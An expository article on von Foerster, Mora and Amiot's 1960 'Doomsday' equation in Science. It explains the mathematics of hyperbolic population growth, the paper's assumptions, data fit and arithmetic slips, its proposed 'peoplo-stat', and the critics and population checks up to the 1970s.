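# Von Foerster's 1960 Doomsday Equation and Forecasts of a Population Singularity

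## How a growth curve can reach infinity on a date

The Doomsday equation is a formula for the number of people alive in a given year. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), a short article in the journal *Science*, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population reaching back to the time of Christ. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their formula is

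N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the quantity under the line shrinks to nothing and N grows past every limit. The decimal works out at 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the three put that date in their title.

The doomsday equation is unrelated to the doomsday argument, which estimates how many humans will ever live from a person's position in the order of births. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed that argument in 1983. The doomsday equation is also different from the McKendrick–von Foerster equation, which describes how a population's age structure changes over time. Anderson McKendrick published that equation in 1926, and von Foerster published it independently in 1959.

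An exponential curve, the usual example of runaway growth, is finite on every date. A curve that reaches infinity on a particular date must follow a different growth law.

### Three laws of growth

The level of a population, N, is the number of people in it. Its growth rate is the yearly increase, dN/dt, divided by the level, or (dN/dt)/N. A country of 50 million people that gains 500,000 in a year has a growth rate of 1 percent. An equation that relates dN/dt to N is a differential equation, and solving it means finding the curve that satisfies it at every moment. The three laws differ only in how the growth rate depends on the level.

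Suppose first that it does not respond at all, and stays at a fixed value r. Then

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N(t) = N(0) · e^(rt).

This is exponential growth, the law that Thomas Malthus assumed in 1798. The doubling time is about 0.69/r regardless of population size, so at 1 percent a year any population doubles in 69 years. The curve eventually passes any given number, but larger numbers take longer to reach. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, repeats economist Robert Solow's joke about the difference between passing every bound eventually and passing "any stated bound before Christmas".

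The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst made the growth rate fall as the population approached a ceiling M, the carrying capacity of its environment:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M), with the solution N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − h))),

where h is the date at which the population is half of M. This is logistic growth. Far below the ceiling the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential; later it bends over and flattens into an S. It fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well, as von Foerster and colleagues granted before they went the other way.

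Hyperbolic growth is the case in which the growth rate rises with the level. In its simplest form the two are proportional, so that twice as many people means twice the percentage increase. The growth rate is then aN, for some constant a, and

dN/dt = aN².

### Where the date comes from

To solve this, divide both sides by N²:

(1/N²) · dN/dt = a.

By the ordinary rules of calculus the left side is the rate of change of −1/N. So

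d(1/N)/dt = −a,

and the rest is arithmetic. Think of 1/N as each person's share of something fixed, such as the land surface of the Earth. The equation makes that share fall by the same amount every year (not by the same percentage, which would be the exponential case). A positive number that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when the share per person is zero the number of people is infinite.

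If the population is N₁ in the year t₁, then 1/N starts at 1/N₁ and reaches zero after 1/(aN₁) years. Call the year in which it does so t₀, the singularity date. Counting back from there, 1/N = a(t₀ − t), and turning both sides over gives

N = C / (t₀ − t), where C = 1/a.

Brown University's *Existence and Uniqueness* lecture notes (2023) solve the simplest version, y′ = y² with y = 1 at time t = 0, and get y = 1/(1 − t). The value is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it is undefined at t = 1.

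The remaining time, t₀ − t, is written τ. Since aN₁ is the growth rate in the starting year, the remaining time is one divided by the current growth rate. A population on this curve growing at 1 percent a year has 100 years left, and one growing at 2 percent has 50. The date depends on the starting level as well as the law, so Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call this kind of singularity "movable".

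### Infinitely many doublings in 2,000 years

An example shows the same thing without calculus. A world has 100 million people in year 0. Its population doubles in the first 1,000 years, again in the next 500, again in the next 250, and so on.

| Year | Population | Years to next doubling | Remaining time (years) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 1000 | 200 million | 500 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
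| 1500 | 400 million | 250 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1750 | 800 million | 125 | 250 | 0.4% |
| 1875 | 1.6 billion | 62.5 | 125 | 0.8% |
| 1937.5 | 3.2 billion | 31.25 | 62.5 | 1.6% |

Each doubling takes half the time left before the year 2000. The intervals 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … add up to exactly 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before that date. After ten doublings, fewer than two years remain and the population is about 102 billion. After twenty, fewer than 17 hours remain and the population is about 105 trillion. Every row of the table lies on the hyperbola N = 200 billion / (2000 − t).

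World population growth has roughly followed the pattern in the toy example. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) describes each doubling of world population in the second millennium as taking half as long as the one before. The halving is only approximate, since by the dates Johansen and Sornette give, the population took 123 years to grow from one to two billion (1804 to 1927) and 47 years to grow from two to four billion.

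### Other powers, and a kind of acceleration that never gets there

The growth rate need not rise in strict proportion to the level. Von Foerster and colleagues let it vary as N^(1/k), with the exponent k to be found from data, which makes the law

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k).

Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, a teaching module, set the solution as an exercise, and it goes the same way as before. Divide both sides by N^(1+1/k). The left side is now the rate of change of −k · N^(−1/k), so N^(−1/k) falls by a fixed amount, a/k, every year. It too must reach zero on some date t₀. Counting back from that date,

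N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t₀ − t), and therefore N = C / (t₀ − t)^k, where C = (k/a)^k.

With k = 1 this is the simple hyperbola again. For any k the growth rate comes out as k/τ, and the doubling time as

(1 − 2^(−1/k)) · τ.

The factor in front of τ is 0.5 when k = 1, about 0.29 when k = 2 and 0.75 when k = ½. It is constant along each curve, so the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the remaining time and falls linearly to zero. *Modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, plots the doubling times of world population against the calendar and shows roughly this linear decline.

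Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive power of N in the growth rate, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. But a small power can put the date very far off. If the growth rate varies as N^0.01, so that k = 100, and is 1 percent a year today, the remaining time is k divided by the growth rate, or 10,000 years. As the power approaches zero, the date recedes without limit and growth becomes exponential.

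A rising growth rate does not always lead to infinity on a date, however. John D. Cook's *Blow up in finite time* (2024) gives the general test. If the growth law is dN/dt = g(N), a small increase dN takes time dN/g(N), so growing from N₁ to infinity takes the integral of dN/g(N) from N₁ to infinity. The curve reaches infinity on a date only if this integral is finite, in which case its value is the time remaining.

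For aN² the integral is 1/(aN₁), as above. It is infinite for the exponential, and also for an intermediate law, dN/dt = bN · ln N, where the relative growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the population. The solution to this law is an exponential of an exponential. Its doublings keep getting shorter, but the population is still finite on every date. The RPI slides show a hyperbola and a double exponential fitted to world population since 1700, and report that both fit. These are spreadsheet fits for a class, so they are weak evidence. But if both curves do fit three centuries of accelerating growth, the acceleration alone can't show whether the curve reaches infinity on a date.

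### Telling the curves apart

Even the three basic laws are hard to tell apart over a short period, for example when all three start at a level of 1 with an initial growth rate of 1 percent a year and the logistic ceiling is 10.

| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 20 | 1.219 | 1.221 | 1.250 |
| 50 | 1.622 | 1.649 | 2.000 |
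| 90 | 2.320 | 2.460 | 10.000 |
| 99 | 2.503 | 2.691 | 100.000 |

One year later the hyperbola has no value, while the exponential is at 2.7. The three curves are nearly the same for the first couple of decades because they all begin as 1 + 0.01t and differ only in terms with t² and higher powers, which are tiny while t is small. The hyperbola takes about 33 years, a third of the time it needs to reach infinity, to exceed the exponential by 7 percent. The estimates used in the 1960 fit typically differed from the fitted curve by about that much. Someone fitting real data can also adjust each curve's constants separately, which narrows the gap further.

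The ambiguous stretch can also be very long in years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, took Verhulst's equation and changed a sign, so that the squared term adds to growth instead of holding it back:

dN/dt = rN + aN², with the solution N = (r/a) / (e^(r(t₀ − t)) − 1).

The number next to the exponential is −1 here, rather than +1 as in the logistic solution, so the curve rises to infinity at a finite time instead of leveling off. While N is small, the squared term has little effect and both curves look exponential. When Yakovenko fitted this curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE, the squared term did not overtake the linear one until 1191 CE. So for about eleven thousand years the fitted curve was closer to an exponential than to a hyperbola, even though its formula has a singularity in the year 3130.

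A better way to look at the data is to plot 1/N against time. A hyperbola with k = 1 then becomes the straight line 1/N = (t₀ − t)/C, which falls to zero at t₀. An exponential becomes a curve that approaches zero but never reaches it, and a logistic curve levels off above zero, at 1/M. Yakovenko, a physicist, writes that he knows of no demographic paper with such a graph, though physicists routinely use the method for quantities that diverge at a phase transition. On his plot, the hyperbolic fit is nearly straight from 1800 and extrapolates to zero in 2030.

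When k is not 1, the plot of 1/N curves, but a graph of log N against log τ is a straight line of slope −k for any value of k. Calculating τ requires assuming a value for t₀, so Smith and Moore have their students try different dates until the points line up.

### What the infinity means

No population can be infinite, so the formula is false at t₀, and it must fail even earlier. If half of all people, infants included, each bore a child every year and nobody ever died, the population would grow by 50 percent a year. A hyperbola with k = 1 passes that growth rate two years before t₀. With a more realistic limit on births, the formula would fail sooner. If the population could grow by at most 4 percent a year, the formula would have to fail at least 25 years before t₀.

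After t₀, the simple hyperbola gives a negative population. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* treats the branch after the singularity as a separate solution, so a curve that starts before t₀ ends there. Cook warns that a numerical method will still return a finite answer for a time past the blow-up, but that the answer is meaningless.

The formula must therefore stop applying by the singularity date, but this does not mean that growth will continue until then. The formula also does not show what would happen afterwards. The population might level off, peak and decline, or collapse, and its curve would look the same until it stopped following the formula.

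Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as at a phase transition in physics. Roodman, who fitted a similar curve to world economic output, cites them with approval but interprets an infinity more loosely, as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside some range of conditions because a factor it leaves out has begun to matter. One factor he suggests is delay. New techniques take time to spread, and a calculation that moves forward in steps of fixed length, instead of infinitely small ones, produces enormous numbers but never an infinite one. The mathematics supports little more than Roodman's interpretation. The population must leave the curve before t₀, but only evidence from outside the curve could show that it will do so abruptly or anywhere near t₀.

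## The 1960 paper: its assumption, its data and its date

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist from Vienna who moved to the United States in 1949 and became a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. He was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and societies regulate themselves, and from 1958 he directed a laboratory at Illinois that looked for parallels between biological and electronic systems. He had trained as a magician before he emigrated. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) traces the doomsday article's argument to cybernetics and its delivery to stage magic. According to MacEachern, Mora and Amiot were von Foerster's students. It is impossible to gauge how much they contributed to the article, but von Foerster's papers show, according to MacEachern, that he alone wrote the later replies to critics,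 which *Science* printed under all three names.

### Coalitions against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues began with a population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nobody competes or meets any danger. Each individual has offspring at a fixed rate and dies at a fixed rate, which is one divided by the life span. The growth rate, which they called "productivity", is the birth rate minus the death rate. It is constant, so the population grows exponentially.

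Real populations face predators, shortages and rivals. Biologists usually allow for these by making the growth rate fall as the population gets larger, which leads to the logistic curve. The three authors accepted this for most species. They wrote that a larger population makes it easier to find a mate, but that the extra competition more than cancels this advantage.

They thought communication could reverse the effect, and used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why. Individuals who cannot communicate well are playing something close to a zero-sum game, in which one animal's meal is another's loss. Those who can communicate are able to form coalitions, and if the coalitions keep merging, the whole population eventually acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile and effective than a small one,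 so that each newcomer makes life safer for the others instead of taking a share from them. Their typical example was humanity, and they pointed to its increasing social organization, the growth of cities in the preceding centuries and the spread of mass communication in the preceding decades.

The step from there to a growth law is short. They took the growth rate to reflect the population's standard of living, so that a larger coalition, which lives better, also grows faster. They then wrote

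a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a is the growth rate and a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. This is the general hyperbolic law of the previous section. They named its singularity date "doomsday" and the time remaining until it "dooms-time".

The authors worded all of this cautiously. They called it "not absurd" to assume that a larger coalition is more effective, were "tempted to hypothesize" that the growth rate rises with numbers, and introduced the formula "tentatively". They had reason to be careful, because the game against nature is only an analogy. They never wrote down its payoffs or derived from it how quickly growth should speed up. The link between living standards and growth is weaker still. Better living conditions lower the death rate, but the growth rate rises only if people go on having about as many children as before, and the authors gave no reason to expect this.

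The result also does not match the hypothesis. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed that the growth rate was a "weak function" of the population, meaning that it rises only slowly as the population grows. But their fit gave k = 0.99, so the growth rate varies as N^1.01 and slightly more than doubles whenever the population doubles. They did not comment on this strong dependence, which matters because a weak one would put the singularity thousands of years away. The coalition argument supports only the claim that the growth rate rises with population. The strength of that effect, and therefore the date, came entirely from the population estimates.

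### Twenty-four estimates and three constants

Von Foerster and colleagues chose world population as their test case because human history seemed to offer the most reliable long record of a population that communicates. They used the whole world instead of a single region to reduce the effects of migration and local fluctuations. They took their 24 estimates, which cover about 100 generations and end in 1958, from the literature. They discarded any that they suspected of repeating another estimate, so that a copied figure would not count several times.

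Most of the sources in their notes are general reference books, including the *Encyclopedia Americana*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, two editions of the *World Almanac* and *Harper's Book of Facts* of 1906. The notes also list a League of Nations yearbook, a United Nations bulletin and studies by the population scholars Alexander Carr-Saunders and Walter Willcox. Nobody took a world census in the Middle Ages, so the older figures are scholars' reconstructions. Two reference books can rely on the same reconstruction without citing it, so removing obvious copies doesn't guarantee that the remaining sources are independent.

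The calculations left out the year 1958, according to one of the notes, which gives no reason. That year therefore provides a small test of the formula, which gives 2.73 billion people for the middle of 1958, about 6 percent below the modern estimate of about 2.9 billion.

To find the constants, the authors used the method of least squares, which selects the values that make the squared gaps between curve and data add up to the smallest total. They obtained three values. (They wrote K for the constant that appeared as C in the previous section.)

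| Constant | Fitted value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | The year in which the curve becomes infinite |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ | The population on the curve one year before t₀ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | The power to which the remaining time is raised |

The value of k differs from 1 by only slightly more than its margin of error, so the data were compatible with the simple hyperbola. The root mean square deviation, a kind of average gap between the estimates and the curve, was about 7 percent.

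A scatter of 7 percent is a close fit for a formula with three constants that spans two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors considered it good enough for the formula to stand on its own as a summary of the record, whatever readers thought of the coalition argument. But the fit can't confirm that argument, because anything that made the growth rate rise in proportion to the population would have left the same record. The small scatter is also weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because estimates that share an error will still lie close together.

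Von Foerster and colleagues did not state the confidence level of their error margins, or whether they measured the gaps in people or in percent. A reader would need both details to judge the margins. If they measured the gaps in people, the recent points would dominate the fit, because an error of 10 percent in 1950 is larger in people than an error of 50 percent in the year 1000. They gave the scatter as a percentage, which suggests but does not confirm that they measured the gaps in percent too.

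Taken at face value, the ± 5.50 years put doomsday between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2032. That range covers only the uncertainty in the constants fitted to the data, not the possibility that the growth law stops holding before doomsday.

### Two printed constants that do not follow

From the fitted values the authors calculated two further numbers, and both disagree with their own equations.

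With k = 0.99, the doubling-time formula from the previous section, (1 − 2^(−1/k)) · τ, gives about 0.503τ, but the paper has 0.445τ. In 1958, with 68.87 years left, the correct doubling time was 34.7 years, while the paper's coefficient gives 30.6. In 30.6 years, the population predicted by the formula would have grown by a factor of only 1.79.

The other number is a₀, the constant in the growth law. Their equations give K = (k/a₀)^k. Solving for a₀ gives

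a₀ = k / K^(1/k) = 0.99 / (2.33 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹².

They printed 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which is the value of k/K, so they probably left out the exponent 1/k. That exponent is only 1.01, but K is so large that raising it to that power increases it by 30 percent.

Neither mistake affects the doomsday equation or its date, because both numbers were calculated after the fit. But a reader who started from the growth law, using the printed a₀ and the curve's population for 1958, would get a growth rate of 1.86 percent a year instead of 1.44 percent, and an infinite population in 2011.

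### Friday the thirteenth

The paper's title gives the date as 13 November 2026, but the fit produced a decimal year, 2026.87. Multiplying 0.87 by 365 gives 317.55 days, which falls in the early afternoon of 14 November, the 318th day of the year. However, a year rounded to two decimal places covers nearly four days, so every date from 12 to 16 November is at least partly within the rounding.

Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, so doomsday would have fallen on his 115th birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told *Newsweek* that the date was a joke and that an error margin of five and a half years was too wide to justify an exact day (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

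On 4 November 1960, the *New York Times* reported how von Foerster chose the day. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) carries an extract from a recent *Science* news report that quotes the *Times* article. According to the *Times*, he searched the middle of the error range for a suitable day and noticed that November 2026 "conveniently" had a Friday the thirteenth. The range contains eighteen Friday the thirteenths, but 2026 is the only year in it when his birthday falls on a Friday.

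The account in the *Times* is hard to reconcile with the paper, which gives 2026.87 as the result of the calculation. If the calculation had produced that number, von Foerster would hardly have needed to search. He may have got a value close to it and moved it by a few weeks or months, or the match may have been a coincidence that he then enjoyed explaining to a reporter. Such a shift would make almost no difference to the fit, since moving t₀ by half a year, with the other constants unchanged, alters the curve's population in 1958 by less than 1 percent, far less than the 7 percent scatter.

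### Charlemagne, Napoleon and Adam

A curve that fits the past may still be useless for forecasting. To answer this worry, von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years if he had known the formula and had the population evidence that could have been available in his time. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30, and by 1960 the margin was about 10 years. They said that "simple calculations" would show this but did not print them. The claim is tested in a later section.

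Even as stated, the improvement is smaller than it looks, because it comes mainly from forecasting closer to the date. Charlemagne became emperor in 800, more than 1,200 years before the predicted date, so an error of 300 years was about a quarter of the time remaining. Elizabeth's error of 110 years was also about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon's error of 30 years was about a seventh. The 10-year error that von Foerster and colleagues allowed was also about a seventh of the 69 years left after their last observation.

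The authors also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last data point, a figure they got by comparing the years from 1958 to 2027 with the years from the birth of Christ to 1958. Measured in people, the extrapolation is much larger, because more than 95 percent of the growth up to a population of 100 billion, and all the growth beyond it, falls between 1958 and 2027.

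They then ran the formula backwards, for fun, as they put it. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. For 12 million years ago, they gave a limit of perhaps 15,000 "Abominable Coal Men" in Tuscany, a reference to *Oreopithecus*, a fossil ape then in the news. (The formula gives about 17,600; rounding k to 1 gives the printed figure.) Adam, the point at which N = 1, comes out at about 200 billion years ago, although 1960 estimates put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. The population would then have taken more than 100 billion years to reach two.

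Von Foerster and his coauthors excused the formula's result for Adam by saying that it assumes individuals who communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning far enough back. They therefore recognized that the formula is valid only while the mechanism behind it operates. They set a limit in the distant past, where the formula gave silly answers, but expected it to hold for nearly all the time left before the predicted doomsday.

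### Squeezed to death

Von Foerster and his co-authors presented their result as a contribution to the 1950s dispute over population growth. In their account, the optimists welcomed growth because it brought them more customers, voters or "devoted souls" (for which the article's notes cite the Book of Genesis), and trusted technology to feed everyone. The pessimists expected growth to exhaust natural resources, poison the environment and leave people living on the edge of existence.

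Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food. The population had stayed close to the same curve through several technological revolutions in two thousand years. From this they inferred a principle of "adequate technology", that people had always managed to feed themselves or had always produced enough people to master the task. Because the principle had held for more than 100 generations, they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would hold for at least three more, which was long enough to reach 2026. They therefore rejected the pessimists' prediction of starvation and wrote that the great-great-grandchildren of people alive in 1960 would instead be "squeezed to death."

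The formula lets us calculate when the squeezing would start. The 1960 paper gives the Earth's land area as 52.7 million square miles, and one side of its graph shows people per square mile, with the densities of places such as Japan, India and Africa marked for comparison. One year before t₀, the formula gives 179 billion people, or about 3,400 per square mile, which is roughly the density of Bangladesh today. One day before t₀, each person has just over two square meters of land, and about eleven hours before, one square meter. A literal squeeze would therefore happen only in the last days, well after the population was growing faster than human births could allow, so the sentence conveys overcrowding but does not describe a possible event.

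The more serious argument, about food, is an induction from the fit. The population had kept to the curve through the spread of farming, printing and steam, so the authors expected the next inventions to keep it there. That gives some reason to doubt that famine would end the growth, but no reason to think that nothing else could. The authors themselves went on to propose another way it could end.

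### The peoplo-stat

Malthus had expected famine and disease to hold populations down. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people could instead control their numbers deliberately, as they already controlled much else, because social forces now shaped their surroundings more than natural ones did. They had in mind a "peoplo-stat", which would regulate the world's population as a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, by comparing it with a setting and acting to close the gap. MacEachern notes that the thermostat was a favorite example among cyberneticists.

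They considered the choice of a target population less important than the harder problem of keeping the population steady at any level. That requires births to equal deaths. Since nobody proposed to shorten lives, and life spans were getting longer, only the birth rate could be adjusted. They estimated that in 1960 it would have to fall by about half, which they equated with an average family of just over two children. Delay would make the task harder because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

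Halving the birth rate is not quite the same as having two-child families. A fast-growing population has many young people, so even if each couple has only two children, births can exceed deaths for decades while the young grow up and have families. This effect cannot appear in the article's equations because all individuals in them behave identically and have no ages, although von Foerster had published his equation for the age structure of a population only the year before.

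The article lists legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the cancellation of tax deductions as possible means of population control. The authors presented these as other people's suggestions and neither endorsed nor rejected them. In November 1960, Time magazine reported that von Foerster considered such taxes "comparatively painless", and noted at the end of the article that he had three children. The last suggestion on the list was emigration into space, about which the authors regretted only that the travelers could not have permits to return.

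This proposal changes the logic of the whole article. The article's central assumption is that people who communicate can act together against whatever threatens them. In the equation, this ability drives the population towards infinity, but it would also let people act together against overcrowding, and then the growth law would stop applying. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but not of the article, which ends by asking people to have fewer children, although it proposes a control mechanism rather than millions of separate decisions.

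### Warning, satire or demonstration

Readers have disagreed about the article's purpose since it appeared. MacEachern lists three possibilities, which are a dire warning, a satire on the population fears of the time, and a mathematical parlor trick. Von Foerster never publicly explained his purpose, and he did not write about human population again after his exchanges with the critics.

The text contains several jokes, including the birthday, the Coal Men, Adam and the space travelers. MacEachern found that an earlier draft had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to the funnier "be squeezed". But satire doesn't explain everything in the paper. The authors acknowledged a grant from the National Institutes of Health, collected and checked their data, and published error margins that undercut their own title. Von Foerster also took criticism seriously. When the editor of *Science*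 sent him a letter that he took for an attack, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned shortly before publication that the letter was a joke. He would probably have recognized this if he had only been joking himself.

It is equally hard to believe that von Foerster expected the population to become infinite. According to the article's subtitle, the population will do so on the date in the title "if it grows as it has grown" for the past two thousand years, and he would have had no reason to propose a peoplo-stat if he thought doom was certain. Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in the infinity and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. The magazine did not quote him on this, so the claim may be the reporter's inference. MacEachern, after reading the archive, told Gibbs that he also doubts the authors thought humanity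 would end on that day.

The condition was still easy to overlook. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), which appeared two weeks after the article, omitted it from the headline.

Most of this evidence fits a reading of the paper as a demonstration meant to warn people. Von Foerster and his co-authors took a trend that fitted the record, followed it to an impossible result and concluded that people would have to change the trend deliberately. On this reading, the date is a joke and the infinite population is a device for making the point, but the paper still contains a real forecast that, without deliberate control of births, the population would stay near the curve for about three more generations. Von Foerster's confidence in "adequate technology" makes sense only if he meant the forecast seriously.

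The kind of control he wanted is less clear. Some people who worried about population in 1960 wanted contraception to be freely available, while others favored licenses for childbirth or an end to foreign aid. MacEachern's best evidence is a letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the article in *Time*. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and wrote that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied on 1 December 1960 that he agreed wholeheartedly, and promised to use what influence he had "in the reach of my own microscopic radius of action". He kept the letters until he died in 2002.

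MacEachern found nothing in von Foerster's published or unpublished writings in favor of coercion, and suggests that he may have been counting on women's freedom to manage their own bodies. A sympathetic private letter is weak evidence for this reading of the article, whose list of remedies consists of laws, taxes and rockets and omits contraception. MacEachern does, however, put today's birth rate at less than half its 1960 level, the cut that von Foerster and his coauthors asked for. The rate fell without any government building a peoplo-stat for the whole world.

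## The critics and the population record, 1961 to 2026

In 1961 nobody knew that births would fall so far, and the first critics attacked the article on other grounds. Its public success probably sharpened their tone. Walt Kelly drew three newspaper cartoons about the article, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists alongside the scientific exchange. Von Foerster enjoyed the attention, and told the editor of *Science* that he sometimes felt "squeezed to death by the flood of responses", according to MacEachern.

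### The letters of 1961

*Science* printed two batches of letters, and von Foerster and his coauthors answered both. The March batch came from W. E. Howland, the mathematician Marvin Shinbrot, and three medical researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, James Robertson, Victor Bond and Eugene Cronkite. The June batch included a letter from Ansley Coale, the director of Princeton's Office of Population Research and one of the best-known demographers in the United States.

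According to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and plainly absurd, and the authors responded by firmly defending their mathematics and conclusions.

The critics were right that an infinite population is absurd, but the article's case for controlling births depended on an absurd result. Both sides agreed that the population would not become infinite, but they disagreed about whether the formula gave any information about the decades before 2026.

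The best-known objection is that the population's doubling time could get much shorter, but not shorter than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes this from a recent article in *Science*. The real limit on doubling time is stricter, because only some people can bear children.

The objection is sound for the last years before the singularity date, but it hardly affects the forecasts for 1970 or 1990. The curve's doubling time is about half the time remaining until that date, so it doesn't fall below nine months until 2025. In 1961 the formula gave a growth rate of 1.5 percent a year, and some countries were already growing twice as fast. Von Foerster could therefore accept the biological limit and keep his forecast for the next few decades.

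Other critics pointed out that living things rarely sustain even exponential growth for long, let alone anything faster. The 1960 article's answer to this was its coalition argument, which made people an exception. Neither side could settle whether the exception would last with estimates that ended in 1958.

Demographers also had a professional reason to object. Since the 1930s they had calculated births, deaths and migration separately. They usually divide the population by age and sex, apply a death rate to each group to find the survivors, and apply birth rates to the women of childbearing age to find the number of births. They repeat these steps to project the population further ahead. Because they count the women who can have children, an impossible number of births would be obvious. But the projection's accuracy depends on the future birth and death rates they choose.

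Von Foerster's equation assumes that population growth depends on total population. This makes it simple to test, since it has three constants and no room for later adjustment. It also means that a change in family size can't enter the equation until it has changed the total.

Umpleby, a cybernetics researcher who had known von Foerster at Illinois, later described this as a disagreement about causes. Demographers explained growth by fertility and mortality. The natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate, which helped them enlarge the resources available to them. But the two explanations are compatible, because better communication can raise the population only by raising births or lowering deaths. Demographers could have accepted the coalition argument as an explanation for the fall in death rates and still rejected the equation.

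The quarrel was also about who had the right to make such forecasts. Demographers were "annoyed by what they saw as a provocation by outsiders", according to *Science*, as quoted in The Week. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, describes a wider antagonism, often left out of histories of the subject, between demographers and the scientists who blamed environmental damage on population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were unusual among those scientists because they wanted fewer births but dismissed the danger of famine.

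Outside the journals, people cited the article to support their own causes. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it before a Canadian parliamentary committee to argue that farmers would need pesticides to feed the growing population. That argument depends on a food shortage that the article had specifically ruled out. In 1971 the article appeared in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to favor more births.

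### Projections and forecasts

The last exchange began in January 1962, when Harold Dorn published a survey of world population growth in *Science*. Dorn was a statistician at the National Institutes of Health, which had paid for part of von Foerster's work. He wrote that the doomsday article hardly needed extensive discussion after the published comments. According to The Week, he added that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

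Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied on 13 April with a letter entitled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers distinguish between the two terms. A projection is a conditional statement, such as "if a population of 3 billion grows by 2 percent a year from 1960, it will reach 6.6 billion in 2000." This remains true even if growth slows, because the 2 percent rate is only an assumption. A forecast describes the future that the forecaster thinks most likely, and it can turn out to be wrong.

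Official agencies generally prefer to call their numbers projections, leaving readers to decide whether the assumptions are realistic, but readers seldom do. Agencies publish knowing that a planner who needs one number for the year 2000 will use the middle projection as a forecast.

The doomsday article was open to the same complaint. Its subtitle is a projection, because it contains an "if", but the text makes a forecast: "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". The authors could cite the "if" when critics said that an infinite population was impossible, and the close fit when they wanted readers to take the date seriously. If the equation was only a projection, Dorn had no grounds for calling it unreliable, but it also gave no reason to expect trouble in 2026 or any other year.

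Dorn's remark was a forecast, and a poor one by the measure most people would have used. For the next three decades, the world's population exceeded the equation's predictions.

Von Foerster's Illinois laboratory issued his report *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future* in 1966, four years after the 1962 letter, although MacEachern treats these exchanges as the end of von Foerster's work on population.

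### Ahead of schedule

Von Foerster's defenders could point to the demographers' own poor forecasts. In 1945 Frank Notestein, who then ran the Princeton office that Coale later directed, put the world's population in 2000 at 3.3 billion. Kingsley Davis, another leading demographer, repeated his numbers the same year. The world passed 3.3 billion in the mid-1960s. For the middle of 2000, the doomsday equation gives 7.0 billion, about 14 percent above the United Nations' current estimate, while Notestein's figure was 47 percent below it.

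This comparison is a weak basis for judging demography as a whole. Notestein was writing before the large postwar fall in death rates, and von Foerster had 13 more years of data. In 1958, two years before the doomsday article, the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was about 2 percent too high. So by 1960 the conventional method could already do better than the equation over forty years, though nobody could have known then which forecast to trust.

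The mathematician James Serrin published the first check of the equation in *Science* on 11 July 1975, in an article titled *Is Doomsday on Target?* He found that the population was on the curve or ahead of it. The equation gives 3.6 billion for the middle of that year, when there were about 4 billion people. According to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the population reached 4 billion in 1974. The curve doesn't reach that number until 1980, so the population was about six years early.

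Professional opinion on future population growth was then divided. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the demographer Keyfitz (1977) calculated that the population would double twice, to about 15 billion, by 2050 if it kept growing at the existing rate. He also reported that some people thought shortages of food and other goods had already brought the population to its ceiling, which would mean zero growth. The equation required the growth rate to keep rising and to pass 4 percent a year shortly after 2000.

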